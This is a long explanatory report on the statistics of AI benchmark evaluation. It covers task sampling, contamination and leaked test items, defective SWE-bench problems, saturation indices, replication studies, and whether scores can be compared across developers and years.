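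According to NIST's summary, the methods gave similar accuracy estimates for each model on GPQA-Diamond, but their 95% intervals differed in width. For benchmark accuracy, the simple method's intervals were much too wide because it treats differences between questions as a source of error even though the questions are fixed. For generalised accuracy, those differences do belong in the calculation, so the simple method's intervals were valid, but they were still the widest. The regression-free method's intervals were narrower, and the mixed model's were the narrowest. The mixed model's extra precision depends on assumptions about the data that evaluators can only partly check.

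If a model's chances of success on the questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in Miller's example, then 100 questions with four sampled answers to each give a standard error of 2.0 points for benchmark accuracy and 3.5 for generalised accuracy. With unlimited answers to each question, the standard error would fall to zero for benchmark accuracy but only to 2.9 points for generalised accuracy.

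The mixed model can also help an evaluator decide what to add to a test. In NIST's example, a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "Penguins in a Table" (word problems about small tables) and "Formal Fallacies" (judging whether arguments are valid). Their scores varied more from question to question on the penguin task, while their repeated answers to the same question were less consistent on the fallacies task. Collecting more answers to each question should therefore make the generalised score more precise mainly on the fallacies task, and adding new questions should help more on the penguin task.

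Generalised accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark, and it may be hard to judge which questions are similar. Question writers' difficulty ratings for GPQA-Diamond were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the 22 models. People could likewise be wrong when they judge by eye which untested tasks resemble the tested ones.

### How much scores carry over on real leaderboards

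How much adding tasks helps depends on $\tau$, the standard deviation between tasks, which varies by area. If $\tau$ were 0.05 instead of 0.30, 1,000 items on a single task would give a standard error of 0.052, which might be good enough.

A language model's position among other models in one of MMLU's school and university subjects usually seems to be a good guide to its position in another. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) uses archived results from the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, and reports correlations between subjects from 0.489 to 0.991, with a median of 0.916. But all the questions have the same four-option format, and correlations tend to be high whenever a group includes both very weak and very strong models. A high correlation also doesn't show that scores are at the same level, since two subjects could have a correlation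 of 1 even if every model scored 40 points lower in one of them.

Scores on some tasks predict scores on others less well for agents, which are models that use tools and take many steps to reach a goal. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 29,923 attempts by 54 models on nine benchmarks, including ones for web navigation, customer service and software engineering. The models ran in 13 different harnesses, the software that gives a model tools and carries out its actions. The paper uses "task" for an individual problem marked as solved or not, which is closer to an item here, while each of its benchmarks is closer to a task.

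They measure how reliably a leaderboard ranks models on a scale from 0 to 1. At 1, the ranking would stay the same with a fresh choice of benchmarks, problems and harnesses, and at 0 it is pure chance. Their formula extends the earlier variance sum:

$$R = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{BM}^2}{n_b} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_a} + \dfrac{\sigma_{IM}^2}{n_b n_i} + \cdots}$$

$\sigma_M^2$ is the variance of lasting differences between models. The other terms account for models that do unusually well on a particular benchmark ($BM$), with a particular harness ($MA$) or on a particular problem ($IM$), and the dots stand for combinations of these. The test has $n_b$ benchmarks, $n_a$ harnesses and $n_i$ problems per benchmark. A problem that is equally hard for every model doesn't appear in the formula, because it can't change the ranking if every model takes it.

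Spreading the same total number of problems over all nine benchmarks instead of one raises the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Adding problems to a single benchmark helps much less. Even infinitely many would raise its reliability by at most about 0.10, because some models work better with certain harnesses and most of these benchmarks have results from only two harnesses. For the web-navigation benchmark Online-Mind2Web, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. These figures describe how reliably the benchmarks rank models. The benchmarks already rank particular combinations of model and harness with high reliability, at 0.935 or above.

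Spreading the problems can also save money. Hardy and colleagues put the cost of the full set of evaluations at more than $47,000. They estimate that 14 problems per benchmark would give a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144.

These are all projections from a statistical model of a leaderboard with many missing combinations, but Hardy and colleagues also compared their ability estimates with results on four other agent benchmarks. The average rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.789, compared with 0.463 for a plain average of the original benchmark scores. Each comparison covered 6 to 20 models, and most of the intervals are wide, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The comparisons are still direct evidence that results on some agent tasks can help predict the ranking on others.

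### Work that the suite leaves out

The variance formula assumes that every kind of work in $Q$ has a chance of entering the sample. Suppose the suite's makers left out a kind of work that makes up 30% of real use, and a model succeeds on 50% of the covered work but only 10% of the missing work. The model's true average is 38%, so its average score on the suite will be $0.30 \times (50 - 10) = 12$ points too high.

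Adding more tasks of the kinds already covered doesn't correct this. If the score is 50%, the 95% interval with 20 tasks of 50 items each is about 37% to 63%, which just includes the true figure of 38%. With 2,000 tasks, the interval is about 49% to 51%, which excludes it. Readers would have more confidence in the larger test's score, even though it still measures performance on only the covered kinds of task.

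Twenty tasks would be enough if the evaluator drew 14 from the covered work and 6 from the missing kind. With the same standard deviations as before, the standard error is again 0.068, but the bias is gone. The 2,000 tasks from the covered work have a typical error of 0.120, almost all of it bias. But the evaluator has to know that the missing kind exists. Statistics calculated from the suite's own scores can't reveal it, though a sample of what users ask for could. Hardy and colleagues likewise caution that generalising to new tasks like those in a benchmark doesn't show that the benchmark represents all real-world uses.

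The tasks left out of a suite are also unlikely to be a random sample. Makers tend to prefer tasks with answers that are easy to check, and GLUE's makers chose partly by licence and file format. If developers also find it easier to train models on tasks with checkable answers, models will tend to do worse on the missing tasks, and suite scores will be too high more often than too low as estimates of performance across all tasks.

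Even a perfect random sample from $Q$ only gives a good estimate of the average. Burden notes that the number of samples needed to cover a space of tasks grows exponentially with the number of ways the tasks can vary. If each feature of a task has ten possible values, three features produce 1,000 combinations and six produce a million. Estimating an average doesn't require testing every combination, because the variance formula has no term for the number of features. Rare failures are much harder to find. A model that gives no dangerous responses on 1,000 randomly drawn tasks could still have a failure rate of about 0.3%, at 95% confidence, or 3,000 dangerous responses in a million requests.

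## Do fixed task sets become misleading in practice?

A set of tasks can represent $Q$ well on the day an evaluator draws it and still mislead people a year later. Its items may get into training data. Developers may train models for the tasks without seeing the items. Defective items, which hardly matter while scores are low, may come to account for most of the remaining failures. The best models may all score near the maximum, and people may start using models for other work. Each of these problems needs separate evidence, since a study that demonstrates one may have no bearing on the others.

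### Test items in the training data

Outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data, so they look for signs of contamination in what the model writes. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested four public base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test set, with the correct answers, although none of these were in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued through HumanEval's Python problems in order and reproduced the misspelling "examble".

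The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the question, any answer options and the reference answer all matched the original, ignoring capitalization and spacing. They also recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval items leaked | OpenBookQA items leaked | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
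| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

A model that can write out hundreds of test items exactly was very likely trained on them. Qin and colleagues note one exception, a sentence-completion test called WinoGrande. All four models reproduced 12.6% to 14.4% of it, but its sentences come in pairs that differ by a single word, so a model given one can produce the other without having been trained on it.

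The last column of the table is weaker evidence because it marks leaked items wrong instead of retesting the model on clean ones. This adjustment moves ERNIE from first place to last. On HumanEval it cuts ERNIE's score from 100 to 3.66, but a current model would surely solve more than 4% of those short exercises without having seen them. Without the detected leaks, ERNIE's average would be between 68.55 and 85.17. The leak is clear, but the other three models' scores all fall inside that range, so its effect on the ranking is uncertain.

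Hidden scoring rules can leak too. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out in a computer terminal, one task asks for a four-part harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions don't mention vocal ranges, but the hidden tests check them. When Qin and colleagues prompted the model Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges. An automatic judge found unstated rules in the model's answers on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 of 66 for the earlier Kimi K3.

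Qin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task so that it contradicted one of the hidden rules. The newer Kimi model kept following the old rule, so a stronger model's skill at guessing what a test will check is a less likely explanation.

*Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes training GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, on the contents of a public suite called HELM Lite. The model got strong leaderboard scores without any meaningful ability to generalise. This shows that a fixed public suite is easy to cheat on, though it isn't evidence that any developer has done so.

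### Training for the test without a leak

Developers can also practise for a known task, as Chollet warned, or train a model on whatever answer format the graders reward. This is harder to detect than a leak because the training data need not contain the test questions word for word. It is also hard to distinguish from real improvement, since a model trained on many coding problems may get better at coding in general. The score becomes misleading only if it rises more than performance on the rest of $Q$ does.

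One way to check for this is to make small changes to familiar tasks. DeepSWE is a suitable starting point. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, its 113 software tasks are original and their solutions were never added to the public projects concerned, so a model is less likely to have learned the answers from public code. The MaxxBench benchmark changes the requirements or starting code of 89 of these tasks, for instance by requiring lowercase filenames, and adjusts the tests to match.

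Qin and colleagues ran two current models on both versions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The researchers suggest that the models may have overfitted to the original tasks.

But the changed tasks may also be harder for every model. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) reworded items from HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible ending to a short text. Scores fell by about 21 points even for models that had not been trained on the test, because the rewording made the items harder. The MaxxBench comparison includes no model known not to have trained for DeepSWE, so overfitting could explain all, some or none of its drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points. Kimi was also ahead on both versions. Training toward known tasks is among the most plausible of the five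 failures, but this is thin evidence for how much it distorts scores.

### Defective items in two coding benchmarks

An item is defective if a correct answer can fail it or a wrong answer can pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using what had been the standard test for coding agents. Each problem in SWE-bench Verified comes from an issue reported in one of 12 public Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and its solution must pass tests the model can't see. The original SWE-bench of 2023 sometimes rejected correct solutions, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of its problems, three per problem, and in August 2024 released SWE-bench Verified, the 500 problems that passed the review.

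By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. It had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description didn't give. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behavior that the description didn't mention. A problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests check the fixes for three.

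The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 problems that OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose problems that a model had often failed, and overly strict tests cause such failures, so the figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark. The audit found 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the 500, and there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit. This selection is also likely to miss tests that are too lenient, since models tend to pass those. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) cites evidence of such tests from studies in which solutions that passed SWE-bench's tests failed the developers' broader ones.

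The flawed problems were in the set from the start, but they account for a larger share of a model's failures as scores rise. Suppose a model fails all 82 of them. If it scores 20% on the 500 problems, the flawed ones make up about a fifth of its 400 failures. If it scores 80%, they make up 82 of its 100 failures. A model that solved every other problem would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best result at the time of the audit.

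A model can get past this limit if it already has information about what the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description doesn't specify. The model's written reasoning mentions that Django, the web framework in question, may have added this parameter around version 4.1.

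OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description. Gemini did so for one problem after GPT-5 gave it only the problem's identifier. These tests show that the models had seen some of the benchmark, but OpenAI did not estimate how much this raised their scores. Its claim that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvement in real software work goes further than its evidence. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points to a possible strategic motive for retiring the benchmark, because a contaminated benchmark can make rivals' models look better than they are.

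OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more difficult problems. The best pass rate on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 problems based on the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests. AI agents investigated these problems and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken. Human engineers in groups of five judged 249 of them broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the whole benchmark is broken.

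The best model's pass rate of 80.3% means it solved 587 problems. The engineers considered all but 482 problems broken, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Lenient tests can explain some of these passes, since they were the fault the engineers chose most often for about 69 problems. That still leaves at least 36 passes on problems with some other main fault. The model may have guessed the missing requirements or remembered them, or the faults may have been less serious than the engineers thought. Defects can evidently raise a score as well as lower it, so subtracting a fixed amount can't correct for them.

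This episode complicates the case for both fixed and changing task sets. SWE-bench Verified did become misleading with age, but its replacement had a larger known share of defective problems. A set that stays in use for years at least gives people time to find its faults. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, suggests that every leaderboard should publish audit and leak-check results, along with a second score on any cleaner subset. Evaluators could then keep the same tasks and show readers how much the doubtful ones affect the score.

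### When the best models score the same

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks to find out which ones become saturated. They collected candidates from developers' reports on their own models and from widely cited papers, then added others to cover missing types, such as multilingual tests.

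Their index depends on the best score on a benchmark, $s_1$, the fifth-best score, $s_5$, and the number of items, $n$:

$$S_{\text{index}} = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{SE_\Delta}\right)^2\right], \quad SE_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

The index is 1 if the five best models have the same score, and it approaches 0 as the gap between first and fifth grows relative to its standard error. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, including 14 at 0.9 or above.

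Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of $n$ in this formula, where the ordinary standard error has $n$, to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. This change can greatly raise the index. For example, if the best model scores 92% on a benchmark of 1,000 items and the fifth-best scores 88%, the gap is about three ordinary standard errors, which most statisticians would consider clear evidence of a difference. But the index is 0.75, so the benchmark counts as highly saturated. With $n$ in the formula, the index would be about 0.0001.

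When Akhtar and colleagues tested this change on their own data, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band out of five, although the order from most to least saturated was similar, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The study is therefore more reliable for comparing how saturated benchmarks are than for counting how many are saturated. The index also uses the best observed score in place of the highest possible one, so a benchmark on which five models are all stuck at 40% would count as saturated.

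Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. Saturation was high in 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant by itself. In a regression with many factors, age and the number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, but this is partly built into the formula, because a larger $n$ reduces the standard error, so the same gap produces lower measured saturation.

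Most design features that people expect to help made no clear difference. Benchmarks with open-ended answers did no better than those with fixed options, and avoiding question templates didn't help either. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable, but they were also younger, at 32.9 months on average compared with 48.9 for English-only ones. Benchmarks assembled by experts were less saturated at similar ages, but this result is only suggestive because age differed so much between the types of authorship.

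Akhtar and colleagues also found no difference in saturation between benchmarks with public and private test data, and they conclude that hiding the data doesn't prevent saturation by itself. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If private benchmarks became saturated at the overall rate, there would be a 7% chance that none of the four were saturated, so even that result would not have been significant at the usual 5% level.

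Secrecy can keep test items out of the training data, but it won't stop scores from reaching the top if models really master the task. Akhtar and colleagues accept that saturation can be a sign of success. A firm may still correctly conclude from a saturated benchmark that all the leading models can do a certain kind of work. The benchmark misleads only someone who treats small differences at the top as real or concludes that the models are equally good at everything else.

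Making a benchmark harder can bias it against the models used to select its questions. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test, kept only questions that five chosen models all got wrong. A sixth model that was no better overall would fail different questions, so it could score well above those five.

### New items of the same kind

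The most direct way to check whether an old test is still reliable is to create new items by the same method and give them to the same models. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) did this in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* CIFAR-10 is a well-known set of small photographs that image classifiers sort into ten categories. For years, researchers had chosen models by their scores on the same test photographs. Accuracy was 4% to 10% lower on the new photographs.

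If years of tuning had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost less than the older ones. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the drop mainly to slight differences between the old and new photographs.

In the follow-up, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on new CIFAR-10 photographs and by 11% to 14% on new ImageNet ones. The order of the models hardly changed, so the old tests still identified the better models after years of reuse. If anything, the old tests understated the differences between models, since each percentage point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of 1.7 points on the new test for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points for ImageNet.

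The drop should worry people who want to change the tasks as much as those who want to keep them, because the researchers tried to follow the original procedures closely and still produced harder tests.

Language models can also do better on old test questions by learning them from their training text. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote GSM1k, a new counterpart to the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, and accuracy was again lower on the new questions.

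Xiao and Cheng examined how such drops affect the ranking of models. They used existing results for 47 public models on four benchmarks, each in three versions: the original items, reworded items, and newly generated, unpublished items. The models are mostly from around 2024 and include Llama 3 and Qwen1.5. The ranking on the original items had a correlation of 0.997 with the ranking on the reworded items and 0.972 with the ranking on the new ones. On GSM8K alone, the correlation with the new items was 0.988. The lowest correlation for any benchmark was 0.862, on HellaSwag.

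To check that their method could detect cheating, they also added models that others had deliberately trained on GSM8K's test items. One dropped 17 places after the switch to reworded items, and another dropped 10. None of the 47 public models moved more than three places. Only three of the 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed an unusual advantage on the original items compared with both alternatives.

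Xiao and Cheng's explanation is that contamination raises most models' scores by similar amounts. Their method compares each model with the others, so it can't measure a shared increase. The claim in their title that contamination inflates scores therefore rests on earlier research.

The correlations are also less reassuring than they seem for someone choosing among the best models. With 47 models, reversing the order of the top five would still leave a rank correlation of 0.998. That would require two models to move four places, which didn't happen, but the results don't rule out a reversal of the top four.

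Two studies from 2025 differ on how reliable benchmark rankings are. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* found that rewording questions lowered accuracy but largely preserved the order of the models. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* reports significant changes in the rankings, with public benchmarks overestimating the Qwen and Phi models most. Both results can hold if contamination is usually similar across models but sometimes much heavier in a few of them. Qin and colleagues, for example, recently found uneven contamination between ERNIE and the other base models.

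There are few replications with entirely new items for the leading models of 2026. The MaxxBench comparison is the closest, but it includes only two models and changes the tasks.

An old test can remain useful for ranking models even after its absolute scores have stopped meaning much. A researcher who wants to know whether a new model is better than last year's may still be able to use the old items, unless one of the two models has had much more exposure to them. The problem is bigger for a company whose safeguards depend on a fixed threshold, because it relies on the absolute scores.

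### Other kinds of work

Replications of this sort keep the kind of task the same. They can reveal memorised items and show how sensitive scores are to small differences between tests, but they provide little evidence about how well a model handles the customers' e-mails that the firm's coding benchmark leaves out. Researchers have to change the kind of task to find that out.

*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) compares six coding agents from a generation of models at or near the top of HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems. Earlier versions had typically scored 95% to 100%, and the two benchmarks no longer meaningfully separate such agents. On EsoLang-Bench, which uses obscure programming languages, the six agents' scores are far apart, and several times more spread out than on a combination of other current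 benchmarks. The result shows that agents can look equal on an old kind of task while differing greatly in how well they adapt to a new one, although few firms need programs in obscure languages.

Changing the working conditions doesn't always have such a large effect. In real projects, people often edit the code while an agent is working on it. *SWE-Touch* (2026) simulated this with nine models and 25 tasks from each of SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE. Three such edits per task lowered the average success rate by 4.9 points on SWE-bench Pro and 3.4 points on DeepSWE. With so few tasks, the exact figures are uncertain.

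SWE-Touch also indicates how narrow SWE-bench Verified is. In its random sample of 200 problems, 101 came from Django. The reference solutions changed an average of 13 lines in 1.2 files, compared with 730 lines in 7.2 files for DeepSWE. A firm that now asks agents to build whole features would learn little about that work from SWE-bench Verified, even if every item were sound and none had appeared in any model's training data.

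Some newer benchmarks are designed to be closer to what users ask for. *RealSWE* (2026) rewrites problems from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro as more realistic requests. It could not do the same with DeepSWE because only 19 of the 113 tasks were suitable. The best model under consideration solved none of those 19 even with the original instructions, so less helpful requests could not have lowered its score.

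Another approach is to take tasks directly from people's work. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) gives the example of CursorBench, whose tasks come from real sessions with a commercial coding tool. This keeps the benchmark close to actual use, but outsiders can't inspect the mix of tasks or check whether it favours the company's own agent.

The evidence that real use moves away from fixed tasks is indirect, because these studies compare benchmarks with other kinds of work at one point in time, and none follows users' requests over several years. They show that a mismatch can be large, but not how quickly it grows. Measuring that would require records of what people asked for each year and scores for the same models on both the old tasks and the new requests.

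## What is lost when models are not tested on the same tasks?

Leaks, defects and saturation are reasons to replace old tasks. But if two models are tested on different tasks, the gap between their scores partly reflects differences between the tasks. The same is true of scores from different years if the tasks have changed, so every replacement risks making some comparison unreliable.

### Sharing the luck of the draw

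Suppose an evaluator draws 20 tasks from $Q$ to find out which of two models is better. By chance, these tasks may be easier or harder than $Q$ as a whole. If both models are tested on the same 20 tasks, an easy draw raises both scores, and most of this effect cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. If each model is tested on a separate draw of 20 tasks, one draw may be easy and the other hard, and the difference in scores will partly reflect that.

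Let $\tau$ again be the standard deviation between tasks, the same for both models, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two models' success rates across tasks. It is high if they find the same tasks hard. With $n$ tasks per model, and leaving aside the noise from items, the variance of the estimated difference is

$$\text{shared tasks: } \frac{2\tau^2(1-\rho)}{n}, \qquad \text{separate samples: } \frac{2\tau^2}{n}$$

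With $\tau = 0.30$, $n = 20$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the standard error is 0.03 on shared tasks and 0.095 on separate samples. If the first model leads by 8 points on shared tasks, the 95% interval for its lead runs from about 2 to 14 points. On separate samples, the interval for the same lead runs from about −11 to 27 points, so the evaluator can't tell which model is better.

If each model were tested on a separate sample of tasks, each sample would need $1/(1-\rho)$ times as many tasks to match the precision of a shared sample. Here that means 200 tasks for each model, so the evaluator would have to prepare 400 tasks instead of 20.

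| Correlation between the models' task scores | Standard error, 20 shared tasks | Tasks per model for the same precision with separate samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.095 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.067 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 0.052 | 67 |
| 0.9 | 0.030 | 200 |

The correlation of 0.9 is only an illustration, and sharing questions can help less than it suggests. Miller's two fictional models answered the same 164 HumanEval questions, which gave an interval for their difference 8.2 points wide. If each had answered a separate set of 164, with one right-or-wrong score per question, the interval would have been about 15 points wide. Matching the narrower interval with separate sets would take about 3.5 times as many questions, rather than ten times as many.

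Noise from items also reduces the advantage of testing both models on the same tasks. With five items per task, a standard deviation of 0.40 within tasks and different items for each model, the standard errors in the first example rise to 0.064 for shared tasks and 0.110 for separate samples. Separate samples then need about three times as many tasks to be as precise. Giving both models the same items within each shared task would cancel some of this noise.

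Sharing tasks doesn't make either model's own score more precise. Each score still has a standard error of 0.067 as an estimate of $E_G$.

### HELM and its core scenarios

In 2022, language models often shared no test. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, which introduced the HELM suite, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) recorded which datasets researchers had used to test more than 40 models, and counted 405. Two major models, T5 and one of Anthropic's, had no datasets in common in their original papers.

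HELM starts by describing the range of language model uses it aims to cover. It calls each use a scenario and defines it by a task, a domain and a language, such as answering questions about doctors' clinical notes in English. It takes its tasks from the subject areas of a large 2022 conference on language processing, and describes domains by the kind of text, who wrote it and when.

They chose a small set from this space with broad coverage, prioritising tasks users would encounter directly and leaving out what they lacked the resources to run. They couldn't cover every combination of task and domain, so they tried to cover tasks and domains separately. They ended up with 16 core scenarios, all in English, for six tasks, including question answering, summarisation and toxicity detection.

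Before HELM, researchers had tested the average model on 17.9% of these scenarios. Liang and colleagues raised the figure to 96.0% by running 30 models from 12 organisations under the same conditions. They spent $38,001 on fees for commercial models and used about 19,500 hours of graphics processor time. The 17.9% depends on their choice of scenarios, which included some that nobody had used to test any of the models, so a core of popular datasets would have given a higher figure. The finding that two models had no dataset in common is stronger evidence of the problem, because it doesn't depend on HELM's list.

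HELM's "core" scenarios are those on which it measures a range of qualities, such as accuracy, fairness and efficiency. According to a footnote, the label doesn't imply that these scenarios are more fundamental than others, so the core was not meant to define capability. HELM's makers expected the selection to change. They also observed that people can't imagine the full range of tasks until they see technology that suggests new ones. Dhar and colleagues give a similar reason for choosing tasks at evaluation time.

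HELM's selection of tasks changed within 13 months. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) renamed the original suite HELM Classic and introduced a cheaper one, which dropped information retrieval because it was expensive to run and added medicine, law and machine translation. Four of HELM Lite's nine datasets are among the original core scenarios listed in *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023).

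Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which runs HELM, then published another suite, *HELM Capabilities* (2025), made up of MMLU-Pro, GPQA, IFEval, WildBench and Omni-MATH. None of these was in the original core, although MMLU-Pro is an extended version of MMLU. The three suites therefore have no dataset in common, so nobody could compare scores on the same questions from 2022 to 2025. The HELM software went into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

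HELM's headline score would have tracked progress poorly even if its tasks had been permanent. It was a mean win rate, the share of other models that a model beats, averaged over the scenarios. A model that beats 6 of 10 rivals on every scenario has a win rate of 60%. If five stronger models join the leaderboard, it beats 6 of 15 and its win rate drops to 40%, although its answers haven't changed. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on which models are compared. They chose it because an average of accuracy and other kinds of score is hard to interpret.

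### What developers published in 2025

Developers now announce their models' results mostly in press releases and blog posts, where each company chooses what to include. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the benchmarks that 11 major developers mentioned when announcing 139 model releases in 2025. Announcements for 112 of the releases mentioned at least one benchmark, and together they mentioned 231 different ones. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) for only one release.

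These percentages weight obscure and popular benchmarks equally, so they don't show how often a buyer can compare two models. The most common benchmark, AIME 2025, is a set of problems from a school mathematics competition and appeared in 46.8% of announcements. Two announcements chosen at random would therefore both include it about 22% of the time. For HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition and the 15th most common benchmark, the figure is below 3%. Two announcements may share other benchmarks, so the chance that they have at least one in common is higher than 22%.

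Baack and colleagues didn't include model cards, the more technical documents developers publish about their models, and these may contain more results in common. Their data also cover only one year, so they can't show whether comparison has become easier or harder since HELM.

Even when two developers use the same benchmark, they may disagree about what it measures. LiveCodeBench is a coding benchmark, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. Others listed it under headings such as reasoning or work by agents. A reader who compares two companies' "reasoning" results may therefore be comparing a coding test with a science test.

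Developers who choose their own tasks can also pick ones that favour their model. Suppose two models are equally good on average, with the same $\tau$ of 0.30 and correlation of 0.9 as before. Their success rates on a single task will typically differ by about 13 points, with either model ahead. If a developer runs both models on 20 tasks and publishes only the five on which its own model does best relative to the rival, it can expect to show an average lead of about 16 points, even though every published score is correct.

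Baack and colleagues give some grounds for suspecting that companies do this, though the calculation doesn't show that any company does. They found that developers had created, alone or with others, 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results. If outsiders set the list before seeing the results, developers couldn't make this selection. The list could still change every year, as long as developers didn't control it.

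Shared results seem to matter most in the early stages of choosing a model. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks at work or decided against it. The interviewees were comfortable using scores to compare models. A low score could stop a model from being deployed, but a high one didn't guarantee deployment. People working on products and policy often considered even their own organisations' benchmarks inadequate for substantive decisions. Without shared tasks, such users would lose an easy way to rule out some models, but they would need to do further testing in either case.

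### Trends and thresholds

A chart of progress over time compares models that may never be tested in the same round. Suppose the best model's average over $Q$ rises by 5 points in a year. If the evaluator draws 20 new tasks for the second year, the standard error of the change is 9.5 points, and there is about a 30% chance that the chart will show a decline. If both years' models take the same 20 tasks and the correlation between their scores is 0.9, the chance is about 5%. The kept tasks may be easier or harder than $Q$ as a whole, but this shifts both years' scores by a similar amount.

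These figures hold only if the evaluator draws both samples from the same $Q$ in the same way. If the new tasks are deliberately harder, a larger sample won't help, because measuring a trend requires a scale on which the same score means the same ability in both years. Epoch AI, for example, reports that GPT-4 led its index of model capabilities for roughly a year after March 2023, and that no later model has led for even a third as long. Checking that claim requires putting models from several years on one scale.

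Even on a fixed set of tasks, equal gains in score need not represent equal gains in ability. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* points out that a typical benchmark score is the fraction of a mixed collection of tasks that a model completes. Such a score can roughly rank models or show when one reaches a milestone. It is unreliable evidence that progress is speeding up or slowing down, because judging that requires scores proportional to ability. A rise from 85% to 90% may take more or less improvement than a rise from 45% to 50%, depending on which tasks the benchmark includes.

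Thresholds are more sensitive to the choice of tasks than rankings are, because only one model's score counts, so the luck of drawing easy or hard tasks doesn't cancel out as it can when models are compared on the same tasks. If the company with the 70% threshold for extra safeguards tests a model whose true average is 75% on 20 newly drawn tasks, there is about a 23% chance that the model will score below 70%. If the company may draw three such samples and report only one, its chance of finding a score below 70% rises to 54%. Fixing the tasks in advance would prevent the company from choosing among samples.

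Fixed tasks could also lead to the same mistake every time. If the tasks happen to be harder for these models than $Q$ as a whole, the company will keep releasing models without the safeguards they should have had.

### Shared tasks don't have to be permanent

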